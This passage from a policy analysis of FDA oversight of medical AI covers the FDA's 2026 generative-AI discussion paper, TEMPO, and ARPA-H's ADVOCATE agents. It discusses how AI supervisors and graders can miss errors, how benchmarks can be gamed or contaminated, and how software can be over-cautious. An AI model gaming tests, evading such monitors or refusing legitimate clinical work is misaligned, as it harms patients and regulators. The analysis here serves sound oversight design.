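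Kim's main practical complaint is that the 510(k) route relies on equivalence to an older product, which reveals little about a model that learned its behavior from data. Of more than 1,200 AI devices, 96% reached the market this way. The FDA authorized 18 AI devices in 2016 and 235 in 2024. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* reports that the FDA's list of AI devices had grown to 1,614 by September 4, 2026. Kim also objects that the FDA has been moving its checks from before a product's release to afterward, although its record on postmarket monitoring is poor. He considers three remedies: reforming the device rules, regulating medical AI as a drug, or creating a new FDA center for it.

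The conceptual part of this argument is weaker for software that acts autonomously than for software that gives advice. Brannigan accepted that software inside a medical device was part of the device, and he objected to including programs that do not directly examine or treat anyone. An insulin controller treats the patient every few minutes. Congress has since settled the legal point. It excluded some software from the definition in 2016 and created change control plans in 2022, and both changes assume that other software is a device.

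The complaint about evidence is harder to dismiss, but the statute is not the only cause. When a new device uses different technology from the older device it is compared with, section 360c requires it to be as safe and effective and to raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness. The section also lets the FDA ask for clinical data, so the agency could have asked UpDoc for a clinical study like Insulet's. A new center would still have to decide how much evidence to demand, and drug-style approval would not settle what to do when the company updates its model three months after approval.

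The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, makes the opposite complaint, that device review is too demanding. It says that taking a complex Class III device through clinical trials costs tens of millions of dollars, and that review can take up to a year while new models appear every few months, so a product will probably be out of date when the FDA approves it. It expects developers to respond by building software that falls outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Change control plans solve part of the problem, but a plan that let a company swap in an entirely different model would be hard to justify. An outdated model is also less of a problem in medicine than in consumer software, because a tested older model may be better for a patient than an untested new one.

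Others would keep device law and change how the FDA uses it. The Paragon Health Institute would rely on existing safety processes and shared data networks for AI whose outputs vary. The AMA has called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI in medicine. The Congressional Research Service reports that some consider the FDA's current powers adequate, while others would regulate generative AI more like a health care provider. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify what changes to its powers it needs to oversee AI devices. Congress later ordered the FDA to report whether it needs new authority to monitor AI devices in use.

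In 2025, Gottlieb argued that Congress had meant the FDA to regulate digital tools by their clinical use, not by their sophistication alone. He has since asked Congress for a law creating a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

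There is good reason to treat these hospitals differently, because they have the records of the patients on whom they will use the model, their own doctors can see its failures, and they aren't selling it to anyone who lacks that information. But a hospital that builds, approves and evaluates its own model is judging its own work, and it may be reluctant to shut down a project it has spent years on. A wrong dose also does the same harm whether the model came from a vendor or the hospital's own engineers. If Congress adopted Gottlieb's plan for models that act alone, it would still need to require dose limits, escalation and some outside check on the results. Commercial services such as UpDoc would stay under device law.

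## The FDA's 2026 proposal for testing generative AI devices

Generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, composes a new answer each time, so its outputs aren't limited to a set range like those of the devices that already act without a clinician's approval. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might test generative AI medical devices. The agency suggests ranking each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a mistake could do, then examining the software somewhat as the medical profession examines doctors.

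The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a request for comments, not draft or final guidance. It changes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications. The agency leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to do what it describes. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks that the ideas for testing devices before sale fit the FDA's existing processes, but that some of the ideas for monitoring them afterward may need new authority.

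The FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027 include draft guidance on generative AI, but final rules could take much longer. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) cites the precedent of AI devices in general, for which the FDA issued a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy case by case. The first company to bring a generative device through review may therefore settle much of the policy in private negotiation with the FDA. According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The consultancy Innolitics counts UpDoc's conversational feature as an exception, although the FDA's product summary does not mention a language model.

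### A grid of independence and harm

The FDA's grid has two axes. The first describes what the software does, in four levels:

- It gives non-directive information, such as a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event.
- It gives information that directs action, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care.
- It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts fully autonomously.

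The second axis runs from limited to severe consequences if someone relies on a wrong output. Risk rises along both axes, so the safest functions are in the lower left corner and the most dangerous in the upper right.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low on the grid. Advising someone whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain and advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin are both high, even though the software only supplies information in those two cases.

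Two of the examples are fully autonomous. In one, software prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat. In the other, it starts the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. The FDA ranks the strep function as lower risk because a mistake would usually do less harm, so full autonomy alone does not put a function in the highest-risk group. In the strep example, a test has already confirmed the infection, so the software only has to choose a drug and identify patients who need something else. Software that also diagnosed strep from a patient's description could miss a more serious illness.

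"Supervision" in the third level's label could mean that a clinician approves each action or only watches. Liu and Liu's scale places the delegation boundary between those two arrangements, so a company would need to state which one it means.

#### Why "talk to your doctor" changes nothing

Suppose an app tells a man with diabetes to take four more units of insulin tonight and adds that he should talk to his doctor. His doctor's office is closed, so the added sentence probably won't change what he does, and it doesn't change what happens if the dose is wrong. The FDA therefore looks at the substance of an output, and a disclaimer does not move it to a less directive place on the grid. Withholding the dose until the doctor confirmed it would be a real safeguard and would put the function at a different level.

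The agency treats directiveness as a continuum. A conversation may begin with general facts about insulin and reach a specific dose ten questions later, so the FDA would assess realistic whole conversations rather than single answers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, agrees about disclaimers but points out that companies also need to know what makes an output directive. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples from different areas of medicine. The request is reasonable because two companies could currently describe the same app differently and both believe they were right.

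#### Patients as users, and the value of a reviewer

The FDA is considering whether functions for patients belong higher on the consequences axis, because patients are less able to tell when an output is wrong. It raises a similar question about generalist doctors who use software meant for specialists, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The Chamber opposes any presumption that patient-facing tools are riskier. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a later appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The distinction is fair, but it supports the FDA's underlying concern, since the first tool is safer because a clinician will see its output before anyone acts.

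Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this reading, the activity axis is a proxy for probability, because fewer people can stop an error as software becomes more autonomous.

But a reviewer can also add errors, as in the earlier example of prescription renewals. The grid would rank the version without a reviewer as riskier, even though it made fewer mistakes. The FDA could correct for this by letting a company submit evidence on how review affects its product.

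### Ten elements of the exam

The FDA calls its approach to testing "competency-based". Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) first reported the approach, and RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency's statement that the evaluation of human clinicians inspired it only "at a high level". The reasoning is that nobody tests a medical student on every case she will meet. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's view that testing a generative device on every conceivable input may be equally unreasonable.

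The first stage is *benchmarking*, in which the company runs the software through large sets of standardized tests without involving patients. The company must test the finished product as people will use it. Testing only the *foundation model*, the general-purpose model that the product is built on and that often comes from another company, would not be enough.

The FDA lists ten elements in four groups, and a company would choose among them based on the product's intended use and risk. The table applies the elements to a hypothetical product that prescribes antibiotics on its own to adults and children with a positive strep test.

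| Group | Element | A possible test for the strep software |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing danger and escalating | A patient mentions late in the conversation that she cannot swallow her saliva |
| Safety | Staying within scope | A father pleads for antibiotics for a second child who has not had a test |
| Safety | Recognizing uncertainty and deferring | A patient does not know whether a childhood rash was a penicillin allergy |
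| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | A patient with a known allergy also takes a drug that interacts with the usual alternative |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analyzing information | A patient volunteers nothing about allergies unless the software asks |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | A parent enters a 40-pound child's weight as 40 kilograms |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | The instructions must make sense to someone who reads poorly |
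| Generalizability | Consistency | The same facts arrive in different words and in a different order |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Patients speak with a range of accents and dialects |
| Agentic | Planning and using tools | The pharmacy's system rejects the order without a clear error message |

Several elements of the proposal penalize excessive caution as well as missed dangers. Software that sent every patient with a sore throat to the emergency department would never miss a dangerous case, but the FDA counts needless escalation as harm. It also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. These rules stop a company from passing the safety tests with a product too cautious to be useful.

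The agentic element, which applies to software that carries out several steps or uses other programs, includes human checkpoints before irreversible actions. A strep prescription is reversible until the patient takes the first tablet, so the strep software could satisfy a strict version of this requirement. The stroke function could not, because giving a clot-dissolving drug is irreversible. If the FDA made the checkpoint mandatory, it would effectively rule out autonomous stroke treatment, even if the grid allowed it.

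Under the FDA's principles, a company would fix its methods and passing criteria in advance, and the people who judge the answers would be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. But the FDA does not suggest any pass marks. Lenz thinks it has skipped the more basic question of how a company should derive pass marks for a product whose outputs vary, and would have settled that before discussing risk and test methods. Averaging the ten results would also be a mistake, because excellent communication does not make up for giving penicillin to someone allergic to it. The safety elements need their own minimum scores.

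### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Software can do well on benchmarks and still fail in a clinic. The second stage, *clinical confirmation*, could take any of five forms, each riskier for patients than the last. The strep software could go through them as follows.

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The company runs the software on the records of past patients, with invented cases to fill gaps. This is cheap, but each record contains only what a clinician thought to ask, so it reveals little about the software's own questions.
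2. **Shadow deployment.** A clinic runs the software on new patients and records its prescriptions but keeps them hidden from the staff treating those patients. The software has to cope with live data, and its mistakes harm nobody.
3. **Standardized patients.** Trained actors talk to the software. One might mention an allergy only if asked, and another might become angry. The company learns how the software handles a conversation but not how real infections turn out.
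4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the software's decisions in real cases, sometimes without knowing whether a person or the software made them.
5. **A prospective study.** The software treats patients, and researchers record who recovers, who has an allergic reaction and who has to come back. Researchers may randomly assign some patients to ordinary care.

The FDA does not think every device needs a prospective study. For the strep software, the first four forms could show that the prescriptions were right, but not whether patients finished the tablets or sought help when their throats got worse. Decisions that experts prefer may not measurably help patients, as in the Kenyan trial. A prospective study of some kind therefore seems worth requiring when the software removes the last clinician from a decision, even a routine one.

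But such a study is a poor way to look for rare errors. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous prescriptions occur less than once in 1,000 cases, a company needs about 3,000 cases without one. Running 3,000 old records through the software might take an afternoon, while recruiting and following 3,000 patients could take a year or more. It makes sense to look for rare errors in the quicker tests and save the prospective study for questions about how patients behave. The FDA concedes that some of these studies may not be large enough for the usual measures of effectiveness and asks how companies should choose sample sizes.

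#### Good enough compared with whom

The FDA suggests comparing the software with clinicians because many medical questions have more than one acceptable answer. The standard could be the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of "a median clinician in practice". The choice of standard could change a product's result. For example, if many clinicians choose a broader antibiotic than the guidelines recommend, software that did the same would match the median clinician but still promote resistance, and a panel would probably mark it down.

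The agency also distinguishes between the results of a clinician and software working together and those of the software alone, and would choose the comparison based on intended use. For the strep software, only the results of the software alone are relevant, because a trial in which doctors corrected its prescriptions would not show how it performs without them.

The strep software could go on sale after passing these tests, and its maker would repeat the benchmarks periodically. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring of this kind afterward.

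### How far the comparison with doctors holds

The idea of testing medical AI the way doctors are tested comes from academic proposals. According to Innolitics, the FDA cites three: one by Patel and Blumenthal in JAMA Health Forum, one by Freyer and colleagues in Nature Medicine, and a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in JAMA. Bressman similarly proposes that AI earn a license through rigorous training before release and supervision while in use. *Should FDA require clinical licensure* (2026) reports that he sees this as an alternative to the FDA's current routes to market. The FDA's proposal adopts the method of testing but not the license, so a product that passed would receive authorization for its intended use, like any other device.

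The comparison with doctors is helpful because regulators have to judge a general ability from a sample of cases. But a sample is good evidence about a doctor partly because human abilities tend to go together. A doctor who can explain a difficult drug interaction can almost certainly convert pounds to kilograms. A language model may explain the interaction correctly and still get the conversion wrong, so its success on the tested cases is weaker evidence about the untested ones.

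Doctors change slowly, whereas a company can replace a model overnight. If an exam missed a fault, every released copy of the software would have it.

Software can be tested on 100,000 questions and then on 20 rewordings of each, which no medical board could ask of a doctor. The FDA should use much larger and more repetitive tests for models, since these can partly compensate for their uneven abilities.

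Lenz doubts that the new vocabulary adds much. She points out that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, the checks device makers already perform to show that a product meets its specification and its users' needs. The Chamber objects to "competency" because the word suggests a general, human-like ability. It wants companies to show instead how well a product performs particular tasks and where it fails. The FDA already ties its tests to intended use, so its position is closer to the Chamber's than the objection suggests. "Competency" could still mislead patients if a company advertised that its software had passed the FDA's exam for doctors.

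### Where the tests could go wrong

#### Questions the model has already seen

Foundation models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include published test questions and their answers, a problem called *contamination*. Suppose a model saw 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions in training. If it answers all 300 correctly and 80% of the rest, it scores 86%. It would pass if the pass mark were 85%, although it gets only 80% of new questions right.

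The FDA names two other problems with public benchmarks. One is saturation, when so many models score near the top that the test no longer distinguishes between them. The other is that the test cases may not resemble the patients who will use the device.

Keeping test questions secret is the obvious way to prevent contamination, and the FDA is considering whether independent organizations could maintain the test data. Innolitics likes the idea of a shared test because FDA reviewers could compare scores across products. But companies would also have more to gain from gaming a shared test. They would learn something about it each time they took it, so whoever ran it would have to keep writing new questions.

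#### AI that grades AI

Clinicians take a long time to grade thousands of free-text answers, so companies would like another AI model to do it. The FDA says it would still expect independence if the expert judge "is itself an LLM" (a large language model). Innolitics, a consultancy, reads this as conditional permission. It has an interest in that reading because it sells this kind of testing and has lobbied for AI graders since 2024, though the FDA does at least consider the possibility of such a judge.

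A grader that is independent of the company can still miss errors if it makes the same mistakes as the device. Suppose the strep software gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and the grader, which learned from similar text, recognizes only 20 of the errors. The measured error rate would be 2% instead of the true 5%. If clinicians regraded a random 200 cases, they would expect to find about 10 errors, of which the grader had caught only about 4, and they would know not to trust it. Innolitics also recommends checking AI graders against a sample that people have graded.

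Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, which tests whether models flag dangerous conditions, illustrates the difficulty. AI models wrote its reference answers, and the benchmark ranks some of those same models. Cortico discloses this and has begun a check by clinicians. The benchmark also gives each model a finished summary of the patient's symptoms and does not let it ask questions. It therefore can't measure how quickly software would recognize an emergency during a conversation, which the FDA wants companies to test.

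#### Changes to the underlying model

The maker of the strep software may rent its foundation model from a developer that updates it without notice. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes, and suggests contracts and technical controls. The agency's options for overseeing changes range from a note in the company's own quality records to FDA authorization before the change takes effect. Predetermined change control plans are an option for changes the company can foresee.

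Innolitics has proposed repeating a test every night. This works only if the test is large. At an error rate of 1%, a run of 200 cases produces 2 errors on average. If an update doubled the rate, the average would rise to 4, and a single night's result could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 cases, the average would rise from about 50 errors to 100, which would be hard to attribute to chance. A company could also avoid surprise updates by running a copy of the model that it controls.

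The FDA also suggests a *Foundation Model Device Master File*. A model's developer would voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about it, and device makers could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. The FDA would like the file to cover the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results for different groups of patients, and promises to give notice of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file would not authorize the model for any medical use and that device makers would still have to prove their own products safe and effective.

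With such a file, device makers would not have to guess how their main component works. But medical devices are a small market for a developer with hundreds of millions of ordinary users, and the FDA acknowledges the "limited incentive to disclose". The most useful part for patient safety would be the promise of notice before updates. Device makers that were important enough customers could demand this notice by contract, even without a file.

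#### How much evidence each part of the grid needs

The FDA says the evidence should grow with risk, but as Covington observes, it does not specify what it would expect in each part of the grid. Nor does it explain how the grid corresponds to device Classes I, II and III, or which functions are devices. For the strep software, which is fully autonomous but has fairly limited consequences, one company might plan a retrospective study lasting a few weeks and another a randomized trial lasting two years, and the paper gives no basis for rejecting either plan.

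The Chamber worries about the opposite outcome, that the FDA will draw sharp lines and small differences in how a device is described will lead to large differences in cost. It expects companies would then design products to fall on the less costly side. A company could, for instance, add a doctor who approves every strep prescription without reading it, and describe the product as supervised. The Chamber would use the grid to manage risk and plan evidence, but not to assign a device's class or route to market, which the statute already governs. Published examples that state a device's place on the grid and the evidence it needs would help with both problems.

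### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

The AMA favors oversight in proportion to risk, which is close to the FDA's approach, but its policies on autonomy are stricter than the grid. *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the association's delegates asked it to study the licensing of autonomous and semiautonomous AI. Many members do not want such software. During the debate, Avani Patel, a physician from Mississippi, urged the association to affirm that AI should augment physicians and not replace them.

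*Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes comments that followed an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. The American College of Radiology said the agency needed to update its routes to market for generative AI, while AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, said the FDA's existing powers were sufficient.

The American Hospital Association responded on behalf of hospitals with *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026), which it filed on the last day for comments. Vaidya reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for how these devices perform.

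An earlier consultation on how to monitor AI devices in use drew more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting of problems after a device goes on sale. Medical groups thought manufacturers should do the reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules.

The Chamber's members include device makers, developers of foundation models and hospitals, so its letter is a compromise among them. The Chamber wants clinicians' oversight to be central to the design of the rules, and it does not ask the FDA to remove clinicians. But it treats a human reviewer as one safeguard to weigh along with the urgency of the decision and the reviewer's qualifications. The AMA's delegates want the treating physician to direct any autonomous tool.

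Under the Chamber's approach, a positive test, a reliable allergy check and a route to a clinician might be adequate protection for the strep software. The AMA's approach would also require a physician in charge, who might set the rules for prescribing without approving each prescription. Either approach could fit the FDA's grid, because the grid ranks full autonomy as riskier but doesn't prohibit it.

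## Early release and monitoring by the FDA and its partners

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA also asks whether a generative AI device could go on sale with greater uncertainty about its benefits and risks if its maker monitored it more closely afterward. The agency is already testing a version of this approach in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected companies treat Medicare patients with devices the FDA has not authorized.

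### What the FDA would trade

Innolitics, which first proposed the trade to the FDA in 2024, argues that a study before release tests only one version of the software on one group of patients, months before launch, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring, it argues, covers the product patients use and can catch failures nobody predicted. Innolitics again has a commercial interest, but the FDA accepts part of the argument. According to Medical Device Network, the agency's view is that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device behaves in real use.

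These are good reasons to add monitoring. They justify less testing before release only if monitoring can answer the same questions soon enough.

Releasing software after less testing and relying on monitoring to catch errors is much safer when the release is gradual. Suppose software that adjusts blood pressure tablets makes a dangerous error in 0.5% of dose changes. A company that tests it on 300 cases has about a 22% chance of seeing no errors, whereas 3,000 cases would reveal about 15. If the company releases the software after the small test and it makes 20,000 dose changes a month, about 100 will be dangerous, and clinicians who check a random 200 would expect to find one. If the company instead started with 1,000 changes a month and clinicians checked them all, they would expect to find five errors in the first month, and only those five changes would have put anyone in danger.

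While the evidence accumulates, patients bear the risk of injury and the company earns revenue. Some of those patients may still be better off if they would otherwise have gone untreated. But a company has less reason to finish a study once its product is selling, and a regulator finds it harder to withdraw a product that people rely on.

FDA guidance on premarket approval and De Novo classification already allows data collected after release to settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but Lenz finds that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. She also points out that the FDA's quality rules require retesting after release when a company changes a design, but a generative product's performance can drift without any deliberate change.

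### TEMPO and ACCESS

The notice in the Federal Register invites makers of digital health devices to apply by email, naming the device and its proposed use. The device may run on an ordinary phone, computer or wearable. It must be for one of four groups of conditions:

- high blood pressure, abnormal cholesterol, prediabetes, or excess weight;
- diabetes, chronic kidney disease, or disease caused by clogged arteries;
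- chronic musculoskeletal pain;
- depression or anxiety.

ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare payment model that began in July 2026, covers the same conditions. It ties what it pays care organizations to their patients' results, rather than only to individual visits and procedures. A company in both programs can therefore earn money from a device while collecting the evidence to get it authorized. TEMPO itself is neither a coverage program nor a route to authorization, as ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* stresses.

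According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot is open to manufacturers based in the United States whose product meets the legal definition of a device and accompanies outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician. The device must not have the potential for serious risk to patients. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers for each group of conditions.

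For these companies, the FDA may decide not to enforce premarket authorization or the rules for investigational devices. It may also decide not to enforce its requirements for informed consent and ethics board review, which protect patients in ordinary studies. ACCESS replaces some of this protection by requiring care organizations to get "enhanced consent," which means telling patients that the device is part of an FDA pilot and that specific data will go to the agency, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. The FDA has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for these uses, as its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states, and patients should be told this too. Consent does not replace an ethics board, which can demand changes before anyone enrolls.

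In return, companies must collect, monitor and report data on how their devices perform. The FDA suggests that applicants submit evidence of safety and likely benefit, a plan for reducing risks, goals for patient outcomes, a statistical plan and a date for seeking authorization. It also suggests interim reports, perhaps every six months, on adverse events and new risks. Each company agrees on the exact terms with the agency. The FDA's leniency applies only to care under ACCESS, so a company still needs authorization to sell the device for the same use elsewhere.

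The payment model may weaken one of these safeguards, supervision by clinicians. Ross Harper, chief executive of the participating company Limbic, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* that ACCESS pays fairly little and almost presupposes technology that lowers costs. Clinicians' time is a large part of the cost of care, so companies have a reason to cut the supervision that TEMPO depends on, though payment for results gives them some reason not to cut it too far.

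### Whether the first four devices act alone

By September 2026, the FDA had chosen four companies.

| Device | What it does | Does a clinician approve each action? |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom Glucose Health Program | Gives guidance based on a glucose sensor and helps screen for diabetes | It only informs; patients and clinicians act |
| Cadence HypertensionOS | Proposes starting or changing blood pressure drugs | Probably, but the wording is ambiguous |
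| Limbic Unpacked | Delivers talking therapy by phone | No |
| SonderMind Adjunctive Care Application | Supports adults who have depression or anxiety, alongside other treatment | Unclear |

Limbic's product is the clearest case of software acting on its own. A voice agent holds 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) with Medicare patients. The treatment is an autonomous function with clinicians on the loop. Clinicians employed by Limbic are responsible for the patients, review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over, but nobody approves what the agent says before the patient hears it.

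Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating disorders, as well as frail patients over 80. According to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical* (2026), separate software screens what patients tell the language model and checks its replies before patients hear them. If the screening detects a risk, it sends the patient to a person instead of the model.

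Much depends on that screening. In tests, the part that detects suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others had an F1 score of 0.69, which combines the share of risky messages the software catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Software with that score could catch every risky message or only 53% of them, so the score alone is not enough to judge whether the safeguard is good enough. Limbic's exclusions help, but a patient who was not suicidal at enrollment can become so later.

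Whether Cadence's HypertensionOS makes decisions without a human in the loop depends on what "clinician-supervised" means in the FDA's description of it. Innolitics' *Cadence Enters TEMPO* (2026) takes the term to mean that a clinician, usually a nurse practitioner, reviews every proposed prescription. But Cadence (2026) describes software that helps "carry out routine steps" in starting and adjusting drugs, while clinicians concentrate on exceptions and complex decisions. That description would also fit a system that made simple changes on its own. The FDA should publish which arrangement it accepted.

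Accounts also differ on the technology Cadence uses. *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that Cadence uses generative AI, whereas Innolitics finds that fixed rules determine the drug changes. Both could be true if the product uses a language model for something else, such as summarizing records.

### Monitoring step by step

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the three kinds of monitoring in the FDA's discussion paper. Companies would repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for drift. The agency has not set out a detailed procedure, but monitoring for software that adjusts blood pressure tablets might work as follows.

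The software would log every dose change with the readings and test results behind it, the versions of the software and any underlying model, the safety checks it ran, and any later correction by a clinician. It should also log each decision to leave a dose unchanged, because a wrongly withheld increase leaves no order to review.

Clinicians would then check a random sample of cases, plus extra cases from high-risk groups such as patients with poor kidney function. They would count the extra cases separately to avoid distorting the overall error rate.

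Limbic's published research shows how limited human review can become. Its researchers analyzed 19,674 conversations, mostly from a public well-being app. An AI evaluator scored the sessions on a scale that experts use to rate therapists, and clinicians scored 128 of them. If one conversation in 200 contained a dangerous reply, there would be about 98 in total, yet a random sample of 128 would have a 53% chance of containing none. The AI evaluator scored far more conversations, but the researchers had validated it against ratings of therapeutic skill, so it could rate skill well and still miss a dangerous sentence.

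Drift can appear in the software's inputs or outputs, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. If patients received a new blood pressure cuff that read 5 points too high, the inputs would drift and the software would give some people stronger treatment than they needed. To detect drift in the outputs, the company might track how often the software raises a dose. If it normally does so for 2,000 of 10,000 patients a month, chance alone would rarely move the figure by more than about 80. A month with 2,200 increases would therefore be a clear signal, but someone would still have to look at the cases because the cause might not be a fault, since blood pressure tends to rise in winter.

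The discussion paper makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring, though MedTech Dive notes that clinicians, hospitals and insurers may have a role. The FDA suggests that independent clinicians review the samples. That independence is hard to find in TEMPO, where Cadence makes HypertensionOS, runs the medical practice that uses it and employs the clinicians who review its proposals. Innolitics observes that this arrangement can speed up safety reports, because a problem noticed in the clinic reaches the manufacturer immediately. But it also requires clinicians to criticize their own employer's product. An outside audit of how often they override the software, and whether they are right to, would help.

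The company also needs to know when to stop the software from changing doses. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public what should trigger a reassessment of a device, according to Crowell & Moring. For the blood pressure software, a single death that it probably caused should halt further dose changes until someone has investigated. For less serious errors, the company could use a limit like the 1% of audited doses suggested earlier. TEMPO's interim reports would be too infrequent for deciding when to stop if they came only every six months.

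After an update, the company would rerun the original benchmarks and compare the scores. This is harder for conversational software. Innolitics explains that a company cannot just replay old conversations through a new model, because a different reply would have led the patient to say something else. A major update may therefore need a new study with people.

Limbic prepared for this by testing four language models, each on its own and inside Limbic's safety software. The models differed in quality on their own but performed much more similarly inside the software. This suggests that Limbic could replace the model without greatly changing the therapy, but the study covered only single sessions with volunteers, and the models are now well out of date.

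### Late outcomes and missing comparisons

A reviewer can often judge a dose on the day the software chooses it, but it takes much longer to find out whether the treatment prevented strokes. Suppose 1% of patients have a stroke each year and the software would lower that to 0.8%. By the standard formula, a one-year trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the time the results arrived, the company might have updated the software several times.

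Companies therefore measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, but they also need to know what would have happened without the software. Cadence's main study followed 23,638 patients in its care program. The share with blood pressure at target rose from 21.5% to 36.6%, which Cadence advertises as a 70% relative increase. The study had no control group, and programs tend to enroll people when their readings are high, so some of those readings would have fallen anyway. Only 57% of the patients were still measuring their blood pressure after a year, and people who were doing badly may have been more likely to stop.

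It is also unclear how much the study shows about the software. According to Innolitics, HypertensionOS encodes a protocol that Cadence's staff had been running by hand. The results may therefore mainly reflect the work of nurses and doctors, which would make them weaker evidence for software that takes over part of that work.

TEMPO's performance goals would not solve this problem. If the goal were for 35% of patients to reach their target, a company could meet it with a device that did nothing, as long as enough patients would have improved anyway. A better design would randomly assign some clinics or patients to start a few months later than others. Everyone would eventually get the device, and until then the late starters would serve as a comparison group.

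### ADVOCATE and software that supervises software

The federal government is also funding a more ambitious autonomous product. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research, launched the ADVOCATE program in January 2026. The program aims to develop an AI agent that manages advanced heart disease around the clock, including by writing and changing prescriptions (ARPA-H). EverGlade's *ARPA-H’s ADVOCATE Program* reports that a high degree of automation was a primary consideration in judging proposals.

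In September 2026, ARPA-H announced the teams and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc will each build an agent for patients with heart failure. UpDoc plans to check every action its agent proposes against rules written by clinicians, much as its insulin app separates conversation from dosing. Stanford University will build separate software to supervise the agents, and Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the technology in their health systems.

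The agents are meant to go through FDA review as medical devices. The companies must apply within 24 months of receiving their contracts, probably by late 2028. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the program, told Fierce Healthcare (*The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*) that the FDA "cannot authorize an AI doctor" but can authorize a technology for heart failure. No obvious older device treats heart failure this way, so De Novo classification or premarket approval seems more likely than 510(k) clearance.

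ADVOCATE should produce better evidence than TEMPO. According to EverGlade's *ARPA-H Launches ADVOCATE to Transform Cardiovascular Care with Agentic AI*, the last 15 months of the 39-month plan are for large studies comparing care that uses the agents with usual care. Kaiser Permanente plans to run the agents in shadow mode and conduct randomized trials. A laboratory at Johns Hopkins University will evaluate the program independently. But John Whyte of the AMA objects that using autonomous AI for heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns.

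Warraich expects the supervisory software to be harder to build than the agents. It has to work for any disease and detect unsafe recommendations as they happen. Stanford's design has three stages that use progressively more computing power. The first picks out unusual cases, the second applies fixed rules, and the third uses an AI auditor that researches the case and explains its verdict on each claim.

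If only cases flagged by the earlier stages reach the auditor, the system cannot catch errors that those stages miss. Suppose the agents make 100,000 decisions a month and 500 are wrong. If the first two stages flag 300 of the wrong decisions and the auditor recognizes 90% of those, the system catches 270 and misses 230. Even a perfect auditor would catch only 30 more, because the other 200 never reach it. The earlier stages are most likely to miss errors that look ordinary, such as a common dose of a common drug for a patient who should not take it.

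The supervisor may also lack the same facts as the agent. If a patient never mentions that she has stopped taking her tablets, both programs will read a record that shows no problem. Like a clinician who only approves orders, the supervisor may overlook omissions, such as a blood test that the agent should have ordered. It may also make the same mistakes as the agent, as an AI grader may with the program it checks.

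Testing can reveal some of these gaps. Evaluators could plant known errors among the agents' decisions, including omissions and wrong doses that look ordinary, and count how many the supervisor catches. They would need to repeat this after every update to the agents or the supervisor. Clinicians should also review a random sample of the decisions the supervisor passed.

### What accreditors ask of hospitals

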